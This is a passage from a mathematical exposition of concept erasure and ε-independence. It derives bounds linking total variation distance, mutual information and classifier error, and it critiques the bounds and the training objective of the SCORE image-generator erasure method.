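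When one value is more common, always guessing it succeeds with probability $\max(\pi,1-\pi)$. Seeing $Z$ can raise this probability by at most $\min(\pi,1-\pi)\,\varepsilon$. If a disease affects 1% of patients and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the gain in accuracy is at most 0.0001.

An attacker may care about more than the number of correct guesses. An insurer, for example, might lose more by missing a sick customer than by wrongly suspecting a healthy one. Rassouli and Gündüz consider any loss that always lies between $-L$ and $L$. They compare the attacker's best choice of belief about $C$ before and after seeing $Z$, and prove that seeing $Z$ reduces the average loss by at most $4L\,T(C;Z)$. If the values of $C$ are equally common, this bound is $2L\varepsilon$. The bound is loose for simple guessing, where a loss of 1 for each wrong guess gives a limit of $2\varepsilon$ although the true reduction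 is at most $\varepsilon/2$. Logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so the theorem does not cover mutual information, which needs separate inequalities.

#### Classifiers that use Z

A yes/no classifier accepts some values of $Z$ and rejects the rest. Acceptance is therefore an event, and its probability differs between the groups by at most $\varepsilon$. This difference is called the demographic parity gap. The same limit applies to a classifier that makes some decisions at random, because using it is equivalent to choosing a fixed classifier at random. So a company that releases an ε-independent representation knows a limit on the gap of every classifier its customers might build from $Z$ alone. The résumé firm would produce the largest possible gap, 0.4, by interviewing only applicants with code 1.

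$\varepsilon$ limits the difference between the rates, not their ratio. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, an employer could hire 2% of women and 1% of men. A gap of one percentage point would matter much less if the employer hired about half of all applicants.

γ-fairness does not bound equalised odds for every classifier, although Kozdoba and colleagues, citing earlier work, say it does. Equalised odds requires the two groups to receive the positive answer equally often among people with the same true outcome. Suppose half of women and a quarter of men have professional experience. Let $Z=1$ for every experienced applicant and for a randomly chosen third of the inexperienced men, and let $Z=0$ for everyone else. Then $Z=1$ for half of each group, so $\gamma=0$. But a classifier that treats $Z=1$ as "experienced" gives the positive answer to a third of inexperienced men and to no inexperienced women.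 Independence and separation conflict here again, so limiting the equalised odds gap requires a separate condition within each outcome.

For an image generator, one event could be a detector recognising the erased style in an image. Under ε-independence, the probability of this event is at most $\varepsilon$ higher for prompts that name the style than for prompts that do not. Fu and colleagues describe exact independence as a form of demographic parity in which the two kinds of prompt replace two groups of people.

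They also compare it with differential privacy, a standard that limits how much published results can depend on any one person's data. Applied to a concept, the standard requires

$$P_1(E)\le e^{a}P_0(E)+\delta$$

for every event $E$, and the same with the groups exchanged. Fu and colleagues observe that exact independence is the case $a=\delta=0$. ε-independence is the case $a=0$, $\delta=\varepsilon$. The additive term $\delta$ is what permits the rare giveaway, because an event may have probability $\delta$ in one group and never occur in the other.

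#### Further processing and related attributes

Processing $Z$ cannot increase the total variation distance, and Rassouli and Gündüz prove the same for $T$. They also prove a "linkage" inequality, which implies that if a second private attribute $S$ is related to $Z$ only through $C$, as in the chain $S\to C\to X\to Z$, then hiding $C$ hides $S$ at least as well.

For a binary $S$, the effect on the distance can be calculated exactly. Each group defined by $S$ is a mixture of $P_1$ and $P_0$, so

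$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{Z\mid S=1},P_{Z\mid S=0})=\big|P(C{=}1\mid S{=}1)-P(C{=}1\mid S{=}0)\big|\;\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0).$$

If 30% of people with a family history have a disease, compared with 10% of other people, then a representation $Z$ that is 0.05-independent of the disease is 0.01-independent of family history. This calculation requires $Z$ to be independent of family history given whether a person has the disease.

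### Concepts with more than two values

A concept such as topic may have $k$ values. The direct extension requires every pair of values to satisfy

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_c,P_{c'})\le\varepsilon.$$

Every classifier's acceptance rate then differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between any two topics. If all topics are equally common, the best guess is right with probability at most

$$\frac{1+(k-1)\varepsilon}{k}.$$

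An eraser reaches this limit if it outputs a tag unique to the topic with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise outputs the same thing for every topic. With ten topics and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the chance of guessing the topic correctly rises from 10% to 10.9%. With a thousand possible authors instead of ten topics, the chance of guessing the author could rise from 0.1% to 1.1%, which is still small but eleven times what it was. A fixed $\varepsilon$ is therefore weaker protection for a concept with many values.

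The definition of $T$ works for any finite number of values without modification. If every pair is within $\varepsilon$, then

$$T(C;Z)\le\Big(1-\sum_c P(c)^2\Big)\,\varepsilon.$$

For two values, the expression in brackets is $2\pi(1-\pi)$ and the inequality becomes an equality. $T$ still gives little weight to rare values. If an eraser's output completely reveals a topic that makes up 1% of documents but has the same distribution for every other topic, $T$ is only 0.02, whereas the largest distance between any two topics is 1.

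### What happens when an observer sees many outputs

Everything so far concerns one output, but an observer might collect $q$ outputs that share the same $C$, for example by asking an image generator for a hundred pictures. Suppose the outputs are independent given $C$.

If one output has a total variation distance of exactly $\varepsilon$, its distribution in each group splits into a shared part and a part specific to the group:

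$$P_c=(1-\varepsilon)\,R+\varepsilon\,S_c.$$

For the résumé codes, $\varepsilon$ is 0.4. With probability 0.6, the code comes from a distribution $R$ that is the same for women and men. With probability 0.4, it is 1 for a woman and 3 for a man.

All $q$ outputs come from the shared part with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^q$, and in that case they carry no information about $C$. The distance for the whole collection is therefore at most

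$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^q.$$

Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, states the inequality for two outputs. If their distances are $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the combined distance is at most $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$. Applying this bound repeatedly gives the formula above.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $q=100$, the limit is 0.63. With equal priors, an observer who could be right at most 50.5% of the time from one output might be right 82% of the time from a hundred. Keeping the total distance below 0.1 in every case would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.001 for each output.

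#### Giveaways and biased coins

An eraser reaches the limit if each output contains a certain mark with probability 0.01 when $C=1$ and never when $C=0$. A single mark then shows that $C=1$. When $C=1$, the probability that at least one of a hundred independent outputs contains the mark is $1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$.

Now suppose each output is a coin toss that comes up heads with probability 50.5% when $C=1$ and 49.5% when $C=0$. The distance for one toss is again 0.01, but for a hundred tosses it is only 0.08, so the best guess of $C$ is right 54% of the time.

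| Outputs | Distance, rare mark | Distance, biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.248 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.683 |

In both examples, an average of one output in a hundred comes from the group-specific part when $C=1$. In the rare-mark example, the observer can recognise that output by its mark. In the coin example, the group-specific part always gives heads when $C=1$ and tails when $C=0$, but these tosses look the same as fair ones. Over a hundred tosses, the expected number of heads is 50.5 for one group and 49.5 for the other, while the count typically varies by about five by chance. The difference between the groups grows in proportion to $q$ and the random variation in proportion to $\sqrt q$, so the distance initially grows like $\sqrt q$. It reaches 0.63 after about 8,000 coin tosses,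 compared with a hundred outputs for the rare mark.

The second toss doesn't increase the total variation distance. If it agrees with the first, the observer's guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and the observer may as well keep the guess based on the first. Polyanskiy and Wu give this as an example of how information measured by total variation can get "stuck". A third toss does increase the distance, because the observer should change the guess if the second and third tosses both disagree with the first.

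No formula based on $\varepsilon$ and $q$ alone can distinguish these cases. Kontorovich proves that the combined distance is at least about $0.18\min\{1,\sqrt q\,\varepsilon\}$, while the upper limit is roughly $q\varepsilon$ when $q\varepsilon$ is small. He uses a rare mark and a biased coin to show that any upper and lower bounds based only on the distances for single outputs must differ by a factor of order $\sqrt q$.

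Knowing the full distributions removes this uncertainty. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that is correct up to a constant factor for any distributions. For outputs with two possible values, where one value has probability $a$ in one group and $b$ in the other, the distance is of the order of

$$\min\left\{1,\;q|a-b|,\;\frac{\sqrt q\,|a-b|}{\sqrt{(a+b)(2-a-b)}}\right\}.$$

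This gives 0.71 for the rare mark and 0.10 for the coin, compared with true values of 0.63 and 0.08. The denominator is small when the value is rare in both groups, so the same difference counts for more. This is appropriate because a difference between 0% and 1% is much stronger evidence than one between 49.5% and 50.5%. More generally, Avital and colleagues show that strong clues contribute in proportion to their size, and weak clues in proportion to the square of their size.

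A designer can get a guarantee without unknown constants from the overlap $B=\sum_z\sqrt{P_1(z)P_0(z)}$, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no outcomes. For $q$ independent outputs, the overlap is $B^q$. The combined distance then lies between $1-B^q$ and $\sqrt{1-B^{2q}}$, by the inequalities in Polyanskiy and Wu's book. For a hundred outputs, the distance is therefore at most 0.10 for the biased coin and at least 0.39 for the rare mark.

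#### When the outputs are not independent

These limits fail if the outputs are still dependent given $C$. In the earlier exclusive-or example, $W$ and $Z$ are each independent of $C$, but an observer who received both would know $C$, so the distance would rise from 0 to 1. The limits can also fail when an eraser releases the same vector repeatedly with fresh noise, because an observer can average the noise away. If the eraser is deterministic, releasing the same vector again gives the observer no new information.

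Fu and colleagues claim that an attacker's chance of extracting the concept falls exponentially with the number of queries. Their theorem assumes that $C$ and the output are exactly independent, and they argue that the whole transcript of queries then carries no information about $C$. Even if they are right, the attacker's chance stays at that of a blind guess, which is one half for two equally common values, rather than falling towards zero. The theorem does not cover ε-independence with a positive $\varepsilon$, where additional independent outputs either help the attacker or leave the distance unchanged.

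## How much information can remain when the total variation distance is small?

ε-independence limits how often an observer can guess $C$. Many papers on erasure measure leakage in bits instead, so a designer needs to convert between the two. For a binary concept with $P(C{=}1)=\pi$ and a distance of exactly $\varepsilon$ between $P_1$ and $P_0$,

$$2\pi(1-\pi)\,\varepsilon^2\ \text{nats}\;\le\;I(C;Z)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,H(C).$$

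The lower and upper bounds need different proofs. Pinsker's inequality, the standard link between distance and divergence, proves only the lower bound, so it cannot show that a small distance leaves little information. If a designer knows only that the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the upper bound still holds but the lower bound may not, because the distance might be zero.

### The lower bound from Pinsker's inequality

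Pinsker's inequality states that any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ satisfy

$$D(P\|Q)\ge 2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)^2\ \text{nats}.$$

If the divergence is measured in bits, the constant is 2.885 instead of 2. For the résumé codes, the divergence $D(P_1\|P_0)$ is 0.498 nats and the right side is $2\times0.4^2=0.32$. The inequality guarantees that the distance is small when the divergence is small, but it puts no upper limit on the divergence, which can be infinite even when the distance is tiny.

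To prove it, let $E$ be the event whose probability differs most between the two distributions, and write $p=P(E)$ and $q=Q(E)$. Recording only whether $E$ happened cannot increase the divergence. So $D(P\|Q)$ is at least $d(p\|q)$, the divergence between two yes/no distributions with probabilities $p$ and $q$. It remains to check that $d(p\|q)\ge2(p-q)^2$. The two sides are equal at $q=p$, and as $q$ varies, the left side minus the right side changes at the rate

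$$(q-p)\left(\frac{1}{q(1-q)}-4\right).$$

$q(1-q)$ is at most one quarter, so the second bracket is never negative. The difference therefore cannot fall as $q$ moves away from $p$ in either direction.

The step to mutual information uses the formula for $I(C;Z)$ as an average divergence from the overall distribution $P_Z=\pi P_1+(1-\pi)P_0$. Subtracting gives $P_1-P_Z=(1-\pi)(P_1-P_0)$, so $P_1$ is at distance $(1-\pi)\varepsilon$ from $P_Z$. In the same way, $P_0$ is at distance $\pi\varepsilon$. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each group gives

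$$I(C;Z)\ \ge\ \pi\cdot2(1-\pi)^2\varepsilon^2+(1-\pi)\cdot2\pi^2\varepsilon^2\ =\ 2\pi(1-\pi)\,\varepsilon^2\ \text{nats}.$$

When the two groups are equally common, the lower bound is $\varepsilon^2/2$ nats, or about $0.721\,\varepsilon^2$ bits. The résumé codes must therefore contain at least 0.115 bits of information about gender, and the actual amount is 0.180 bits.

*Strongly Convex Divergences* (Melbourne, 2020) proves a more general inequality that gives only half this constant for a binary concept. Its proof introduces a factor of one half that Pinsker's inequality does not require.

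Hall (2013), in *Correlation Distance and Bounds for Mutual Information*, instead applies Pinsker's inequality to the joint distribution of the two variables and the product of their marginals. He measures the difference between these distributions by the sum of absolute differences, $V$, which is twice the measure $T$ that Rassouli and Gündüz use. For a binary concept, $V=4\pi(1-\pi)\varepsilon$. Hall's bound, $I\ge V^2/2$ nats, matches the bound above when the groups are equally common and is weaker otherwise. For example, if a hospital publishes every patient's diagnosis and 1% have the disease, the published data leak 0.081 bits per patient. Hall's lower bound is only 0.0011 bits, while applying Pinsker's inequality to each group gives 0.029.

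### The exact minimum for equally common groups

A better lower bound comes from looking at how strongly each output points to one group. For equally common groups, let

$$u(z)=\frac{|P_1(z)-P_0(z)|}{P_1(z)+P_0(z)}.$$

After seeing $z$, an observer gives probability $(1+u(z))/2$ to the more likely group. An output with $u=0$ is uninformative, and one with $u=1$ settles the question. Write $h(p)$ for the entropy of a yes/no variable with probability $p$. The observer's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to $h\big((1+u)/2\big)$, so the output provides

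$$\varphi(u)=1-h\!\left(\frac{1+u}{2}\right)\ \text{bits}.$$

The mutual information is the average of $\varphi(u(Z))$. The average of $u(Z)$ itself is

$$\sum_z\tfrac12\big(P_1(z)+P_0(z)\big)\,u(z)=\tfrac12\sum_z|P_1(z)-P_0(z)|=\varepsilon.$$

The function $\varphi$ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so its average is at least its value at the average:

$$I(C;Z)\ \ge\ \varphi(\varepsilon)=1-h\!\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2}\right)\ \text{bits}.$$

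Equality holds when every output is equally strong evidence for one group or the other. The biased coin from the discussion of repeated outputs is an example, because heads and tails are equally strong evidence for opposite groups. For the résumé codes, where the distance is 0.4, the minimum is 0.119 bits. The eraser that merges codes 2 and 3 leaks 0.125 bits, so it removes almost all the information that can be removed without reducing the distance.

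Hall proves the same formula, with $V$ in place of $\varepsilon$, for any pair of two-valued variables. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Briët and Harremoës, 2018) proves it for any number of outputs by averaging over rearrangements of the outputs until only two different cases remain. The distance in that paper runs from 0 to 2, so it is twice the total variation distance, but the printed definition has a factor of one half that does not fit this range.

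### The upper bound

The upper bound follows from the split used for repeated outputs. At distance $\varepsilon$, each group's distribution has a shared part and a part of its own:

$$P_c=(1-\varepsilon)R+\varepsilon S_c.$$

Suppose that each output carries a label $B$ showing which part it came from. An observer who sees the label as well as $Z$ knows at least as much as one who sees only $Z$, so

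$$I(C;Z)\le I(C;Z,B)=I(C;B)+I(C;Z\mid B).$$

Both groups draw from the shared part with probability $1-\varepsilon$, so the label alone carries no information about $C$ and the first term on the right is zero. Outputs from the shared part carry no information about $C$ either. With probability $\varepsilon$ the output comes from a group's own part, and then it can reveal at most $H(C)$. This gives

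$$I(C;Z)\le\varepsilon\,H(C).$$

An eraser reaches this limit if it reveals $C$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise gives the same output for every input, so no bound that depends only on $\varepsilon$ and $H(C)$ can be tighter.

$S_1$ and $S_0$ never overlap, because $S_1$ contains only outputs that are more likely when $C=1$, and $S_0$ only outputs that are more likely when $C=0$. An observer who could see the label showing which part an output came from would therefore learn exactly $\varepsilon H(C)$ bits. For the résumé codes this would be 0.4 bits, but the codes actually leak 0.180 bits. When a woman receives code 1, it comes from her group's own part two times in three and from the shared part one time in three. The employer sees only the code, so they cannot tell which part it came from.

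$Z$ removes at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the uncertainty about $C$. This fraction is easier to interpret than a number of bits, especially for a rare concept, where a small number of bits can reveal $C$ completely. For a disease that affects 1% of patients, revealing $C$ completely gives only 0.081 bits of information, and $\varepsilon=0.01$ allows at most 0.00081 bits.

When the two groups are equally common, the mutual information equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $P_1$ and $P_0$, so the upper bound becomes $\mathrm{JS}(P_1,P_0)\le\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)$ in bits. Melbourne, Talukdar and colleagues (2018), in *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures*, credit this inequality to Lin and recover it from a more general theorem. Briët and Harremoës prove it with a split similar to the one above. They also show that three possible outputs are enough to reach the bound, with one output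 shared by both groups and one exclusive to each.

With only two possible outputs, the limit is lower. Briët and Harremoës show that the most informative case is then the rare mark, which appears with probability $\varepsilon$ in one group and never in the other. It leaks

$$h(\varepsilon/2)-\tfrac12h(\varepsilon)\ \text{bits},$$

which is close to $\varepsilon/2$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. The mark identifies one group, but its absence is only weak evidence for the other.

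| Equally common groups | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, reached by the biased coin | 0.0072 bits | 0.000072 bits |
| Two bell curves with equal spread | 0.011 bits | 0.00011 bits |
| Rare mark in one group | 0.052 bits | 0.0050 bits |
| Upper bound, reached by a mark for each group | 0.1 bits | 0.01 bits |

At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the upper bound on the remaining information is about 139 times the lower bound. How much an eraser leaks within this range depends on whether many outputs each reveal a little about the concept or a few reveal it clearly. If the outputs for the two concept values follow slightly shifted bell curves, almost every output reveals a little, and the leak is close to the minimum. An eraser that usually works but occasionally fails completely leaks close to the maximum.

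When the groups are not equally common, the range is wider relative to the entropy $H(C)$, because the lower bound shrinks faster than the entropy does. If nine in ten applicants are women, the résumé codes must leak between 0.042 and 0.188 bits, which is 9% to 40% of the entropy, compared with 12% to 40% when the groups are equally common. In this example, the codes actually leak 0.072 bits.

### Why Kullback–Leibler divergence has no such limit

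A *reverse Pinsker inequality* bounds a divergence from above in terms of the total variation distance. No such bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence holds for all distributions. Suppose that 1% of women and one man in ten billion receive one code, and everyone else receives another. The total variation distance is just under 0.01, and $D(P_1\|P_0)$ is 0.25 bits. If the men's probability of receiving the first code falls to $10^{-100}$, the divergence rises to 3.2 bits, although the distance hardly changes. If that probability falls to zero, the divergence becomes infinite.

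If women and men are equally common, the mutual information in this example never exceeds 0.01 bits. Mutual information measures how each group's distribution differs from that of the whole population, and a code that 1% of women receive must occur in at least 0.5% of the population. The code is therefore at most twice as common among women as in the population, however rare it is among men.

Melbourne describes a general test, due to Sason and Verdú, for which divergences have a reverse inequality. It applies to divergences that average a convex function $f$ of the ratio $P/Q$ under $Q$, with $f(1)=0$. The largest possible value of the divergence divided by the total variation distance is

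$$f(0)+\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{f(t)}{t}.$$

The first term measures how much outcomes with probability zero under $P$ add to the divergence, and the second measures the same for outcomes with probability zero under $Q$. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $f(t)=t\log t$, so the second term is infinite. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, each term is half a bit, so the ratio is at most 1.

A reverse inequality for Kullback–Leibler divergence does exist if the density ratio has a known limit. Melbourne and colleagues rederive one that they credit to Verdú: if $P$ is never more than $1/\beta$ times $Q$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, then

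$$D(P\|Q)\le\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{1-\beta}\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

For example, if the ratio never exceeds 100, the divergence is at most 6.7 bits per unit of distance. A designer would have to establish that limit separately, because $\varepsilon$ does not bound the ratio.

For mutual information the limit is automatic. The overall distribution contains each group with weight $P(c)$, so $P_c$ is never more than $1/P(c)$ times $P_Z$. Write $P_{\neg c}$ for the distribution of $Z$ among everyone whose concept value is not $c$. The distance from $P_c$ to $P_Z$ is $1-P(c)$ times the distance from $P_c$ to $P_{\neg c}$, and this factor cancels the denominator:

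$$D(P_c\|P_Z)\le\log\frac{1}{P(c)}\;\mathrm{TV}(P_c,P_{\neg c}).$$

For a binary concept, both distances on the right equal $\varepsilon$. Averaging over the two groups then gives $\varepsilon H(C)$ again.

### Concepts with more than two values

Suppose that $C$ has $k$ values and that the distributions for every two of them are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The shared-part argument still works, but the part common to all $k$ distributions can be smaller than $1-\varepsilon$. Each additional distribution can remove up to $\varepsilon$ from it, which leaves at least $1-(k-1)\varepsilon$. The resulting bound is

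$$I(C;Z)\le\min\{1,(k-1)\varepsilon\}\,H(C).$$

This becomes useless as $k$ grows. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 101 topics, it allows the output to reveal the topic completely.

Comparing each value with all the others together avoids the problem. Averaging the inequality for $D(P_c\|P_Z)$ over all values gives

$$I(C;Z)\le\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{1}{P(c)}\;\mathrm{TV}(P_c,P_{\neg c}).$$

The distribution $P_{\neg c}$ is a mixture of distributions that are all within $\varepsilon$ of $P_c$, so it is within $\varepsilon$ of $P_c$ too. The bound is then at most $\varepsilon H(C)$, whatever the number of values. This follows from the main theorem of Melbourne and colleagues, which limits how far the entropy of a mixture can exceed the average entropy of its components. For ten equally common topics and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 0.033 bits, compared with 0.30 bits from the shared-part argument.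 The eraser that outputs the topic's tag with probability $\varepsilon$ leaks exactly $\varepsilon H(C)$.

The concept's entropy, $H(C)$, can still be large. If the concept is the identity of one person drawn from eight billion, its entropy is about 33 bits, so up to 0.33 bits could leak with $\varepsilon=0.01$. *Exponential decreasing rate of leaked information in universal random privacy amplification* (2009) gives an example from cryptography in which the distance is small but the information is large because the number of possible values is very large. It concludes that a limit on mutual information is the stricter criterion for secret keys. This problem cannot arise with a binary concept, because $H(C)$ is at most 1 bit.

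#### Csiszár's bound

Research on secret communication has its own conversion from distance to information. Csiszár (1996), in *Almost Independence and Secrecy Capacity*, studied how fast people can send a secret message or agree on a secret key. The usual criterion divided the eavesdropper's information by the length of the transmission, and he showed that a much stronger criterion allows the same rate. *Secure Strong Coordination* (2020) states a bound of the kind associated with this work, for a variable with at least four values:

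$$\frac{V^2}{2\ln2}\;\le\;I(C;Z)\;\le\;V\log_2\frac{k}{V}\ \text{bits}.$$

Here $V$ measures the distance between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. The constant on the left matches the one in Pinsker's inequality if $V$ is the sum of absolute differences, which is also Hall's convention. Using the ordinary total variation distance for $V$ would give a different upper bound.

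The logarithm on the right is necessary because $V$ depends on how common each value is. Consider a binary concept that $Z$ reveals completely. If it affects 1% of people, $V$ is 0.0396 and the leakage is 0.081 bits, about 2.0 bits per unit of $V$. If it affects one person in a thousand, the ratio is 2.9. The ratio keeps rising as the concept becomes rarer, so no fixed multiple of $V$ can be an upper bound. The distance between groups is 1 in both cases, so the bound $\varepsilon H(C)$ needs no logarithm.

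Csiszár's form is useful when an eraser fails for only a few values. Suppose one topic makes up 1% of documents and nine others make up 11% each, and the output reveals the rare topic but has the same distribution for the other nine. The largest distance between two topics is 1, so the bound $\varepsilon H(C)$ equals the full entropy of 3.2 bits. Csiszár's form gives 0.32 bits, and the sum over values gives 0.10. The true leakage is 0.081 bits.

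*Two-Way Wiretap Channel under Mixed Secrecy Constraint* (2026) uses a looser tool that compares any two joint distributions at distance $\varepsilon'$:

$$|H_P(C\mid Z)-H_Q(C\mid Z)|\le2\varepsilon'\log k+2h(\varepsilon').$$

The inequality has to be this general because the paper compares a real communication scheme with an ideal one that may itself leak information. For erasure, the ideal is exact independence, and the extra generality makes the bound much looser. If the groups are equally common and at distance 0.1, the joint distribution is at distance 0.05 from independence. The inequality then gives an upper bound of 0.67 bits, compared with 0.1 bits from the direct argument.

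### Converting bits back into distance

A designer may start from a limit on information, as in the optimisation problem that requires $I(C;Z)\le\delta$. Pinsker's inequality is the right tool here. If $\delta$ is in nats, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_0)\le\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2\pi(1-\pi)}}.$$

A distance of at most 0.01 guarantees that at most 0.01 bits remain, but converting that limit back into a distance gives a much weaker guarantee. For equally common groups, 0.01 bits allows a distance of up to about 0.12, at which an observer could guess $C$ correctly 56% of the time. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.01 by limiting information alone, the designer would need to reduce the leakage to 0.000072 bits.

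A limit in bits is even weaker when the concept is rare. Suppose a representation contains a sign that appears in 80% of patients with a disease and 25% of other patients. The total variation distance between the sign's distributions in the two groups is 0.55. If 1% of patients have the disease, the sign leaks only 0.0095 bits about it, which is within a limit of 0.01 bits.

Measuring in bits helps when an observer collects many outputs. If the outputs are independent given $C$, the information in all of them is at most the sum of the information in each, because earlier outputs can make a later one partly redundant but not more informative. A hundred tosses of the coin with $\varepsilon=0.01$ therefore leak at most 0.0072 bits, and Pinsker's inequality limits the combined distance to 0.10, far below the 0.63 allowed by the rule based only on $\varepsilon$. For the rare mark, the sum is 0.50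 bits, which allows a large distance, as it should.

### Bounds from a classifier's error

Researchers often report the error of a classifier that tries to recover the concept. Let $e$ be the error rate of the best possible classifier. **Fano's inequality**, which Melbourne and colleagues state for a concept with $k$ values, limits the uncertainty that remains after seeing $Z$:

$$H(C\mid Z)\le h(e)+e\log(k-1).$$

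If the best classifier is nearly always right, little uncertainty can remain. Subtracting the inequality from $H(C)$ reverses its direction, so Fano's inequality gives a *lower* bound on the leakage. For a binary concept with equally common values,

$$I(C;Z)\ge1-h(e)\ \text{bits}.$$

The best classifier's error is then $e=(1-\varepsilon)/2$, a relation that Melbourne also states, so this is the same minimum as before.

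An upper bound on the leakage needs a lower bound on the remaining uncertainty. If the probability of $C=1$ given $z$ is $\eta$, the best guess is wrong with probability $\min(\eta,1-\eta)$. Binary entropy curves downwards between its values of 0 at $\eta=0$, 1 at $\eta=\tfrac12$ and 0 at $\eta=1$, so it is at least $2\min(\eta,1-\eta)$ bits. Averaging over $z$ gives the **Hellman–Raviv bound**:

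$$H(C\mid Z)\ge2e\ \text{bits},\qquad\text{so}\qquad I(C;Z)\le H(C)-2e.$$

When the values are equally common, the upper bound is $1-2e$ bits, which equals $\varepsilon$. If the best possible error is 45%, the output therefore leaks between 0.0072 and 0.1 bits.

Error rates give much weaker bounds when one value of the concept is more common. If nine in ten applicants are women, the best classifier using the résumé codes has an error rate of 10%. From that error rate, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of zero on the leakage, and the Hellman–Raviv bound gives an upper bound of 0.269 bits. Using the total variation distance of 0.4 instead narrows the range to between 0.042 and 0.188 bits.

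Both bounds also require the error of the best possible classifier. A trained probe's error is at least that high, so using it in the Hellman–Raviv bound can give an upper limit below the true leakage. Fano's inequality remains valid with the probe's error if the concept is binary and that error is below one half, though any excess error weakens the bound.

### Two bounds in the SCORE paper

Fu and colleagues use two bounds to support their claim that SCORE limits the information left in generated images. The first, Lemma 4.15, states that ε-independence implies

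$$I(C;Z)\le\varepsilon\log\frac{2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The lemma's bound of $\varepsilon\log_2(2/\varepsilon)$ bits is true because the leakage is at most $\varepsilon H(C)$, which is at most $\varepsilon$ bits, and $\log_2(2/\varepsilon)$ is never less than 1. But the bound is loose. It gives 0.43 bits at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 0.076 bits at $\varepsilon=0.01$, where the correct limits are 0.1 and 0.01. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 or more, it allows at least the full bit. A developer who used the lemma to keep leakage below 0.01 bits would aim for a distance of about 0.0009, roughly eleven times smaller than necessary.

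The lemma's formula has the same form as Csiszár's upper bound with two values and $V=\varepsilon$, which holds when the groups are equally common. The version of the bound in *Secure Strong Coordination* requires at least four values, so it does not cover the case of two values.

Fu and colleagues' proof starts from Pinsker's inequality, which gives an upper bound on the distance in terms of $D(P_1\|P_0)$. A small distance does not limit this divergence, which can be infinite. The proof ends by "bounding mutual information via Jensen-Shannon divergence" without writing out the step. That step could prove the lemma for equally common groups without Pinsker's inequality, since the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most $\varepsilon$ bits.

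The second bound, Theorem 4.2, is false. It states that if the best classifier has error $e$, then

$$I(C;Z)\le\log\frac{1}{1-2e}.$$

If a generator has erased nothing, a classifier can always tell whether the prompt contained the concept. Then $e=0$ and the right side is $\log1=0$, although a full bit leaks when the two kinds of prompt are equally common. As $e$ approaches one half, the true leakage goes to zero, but the right side goes to infinity. Fu and colleagues interpret the theorem as showing that leakage vanishes in this limit, but their formula gives the opposite.

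The proof contains two errors. It correctly quotes Fano's inequality as $H(C\mid Z)\le h(e)$, but then concludes that $I(C;Z)\le\log2-h(e)$, when the inequality should point the other way. It next uses the fact that $h(e)\ge\log(1-2e)$. Even if the previous step were right, this would give only

$$I(C;Z)\le\log2+\log\frac{1}{1-2e},$$

and the theorem leaves out the $\log2$.

The correct upper bound for equally common groups is $1-2e$ bits. The table compares it with the theorem's bound and with the smallest leakage that Fano's inequality allows.

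| Best classifier's error | Smallest possible leakage | Largest possible leakage | Limit in Theorem 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 10% | 0.531 bits | 0.8 bits | 0.322 bits |
| 25% | 0.189 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| 45% | 0.0072 bits | 0.1 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits | infinite |

When the error is below about 13%, every possible output distribution violates the theorem. When the error is 25% or more, the theorem's limit is at least 1 bit, so the theorem is true but doesn't rule out any distribution.

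## What does independence mean for a model that generates images?

The bounds in the SCORE paper apply only to the extent that training brings the generator close to independence. SCORE starts with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at each of many steps, guided by a text prompt. As before, $C$ records whether the prompt contains the concept, and $Z$ is the finished image.

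### How SCORE trains the generator

Fu and colleagues use one set of prompts that mention the concept, such as "dog", and one set of neutral prompts. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The generator produces images from both sets of prompts.
2. A discriminator, which is a classifier that sees only the images, learns to tell which of them came from concept prompts.
3. The generator's weights change so that the discriminator makes more mistakes.

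Let $D(z)$ be the discriminator's probability that image $z$ came from a concept prompt. The generator minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D(Z))\mid C{=}1\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(Z)\mid C{=}0\big]+\lambda\,L_{\text{traj}}.$$

The term for $C=1$ pushes dog prompts towards images that look neutral. The term for $C=0$ has the unwanted effect of pushing neutral prompts towards images that look as if they came from dog prompts. *FADE* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner of SCORE, used only the term for $C=1$. SCORE relies on the penalty $L_{\text{traj}}$ to stop neutral prompts from drifting. This penalty is the average squared difference between the noise that the edited and original generators predict on neutral prompts, and its weight $\lambda$ is 0.1. To limit side effects further, SCORE changes only the 5% of weights that most affect the adversarial part of the loss.

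The printed penalty does not match its description. Fu and colleagues say it preserves the early steps of generation, which set a picture's layout. But they count steps down from $T$ to 0 and apply the penalty only below about $0.3T$, in the final steps, when details appear.

### What the experiments measured

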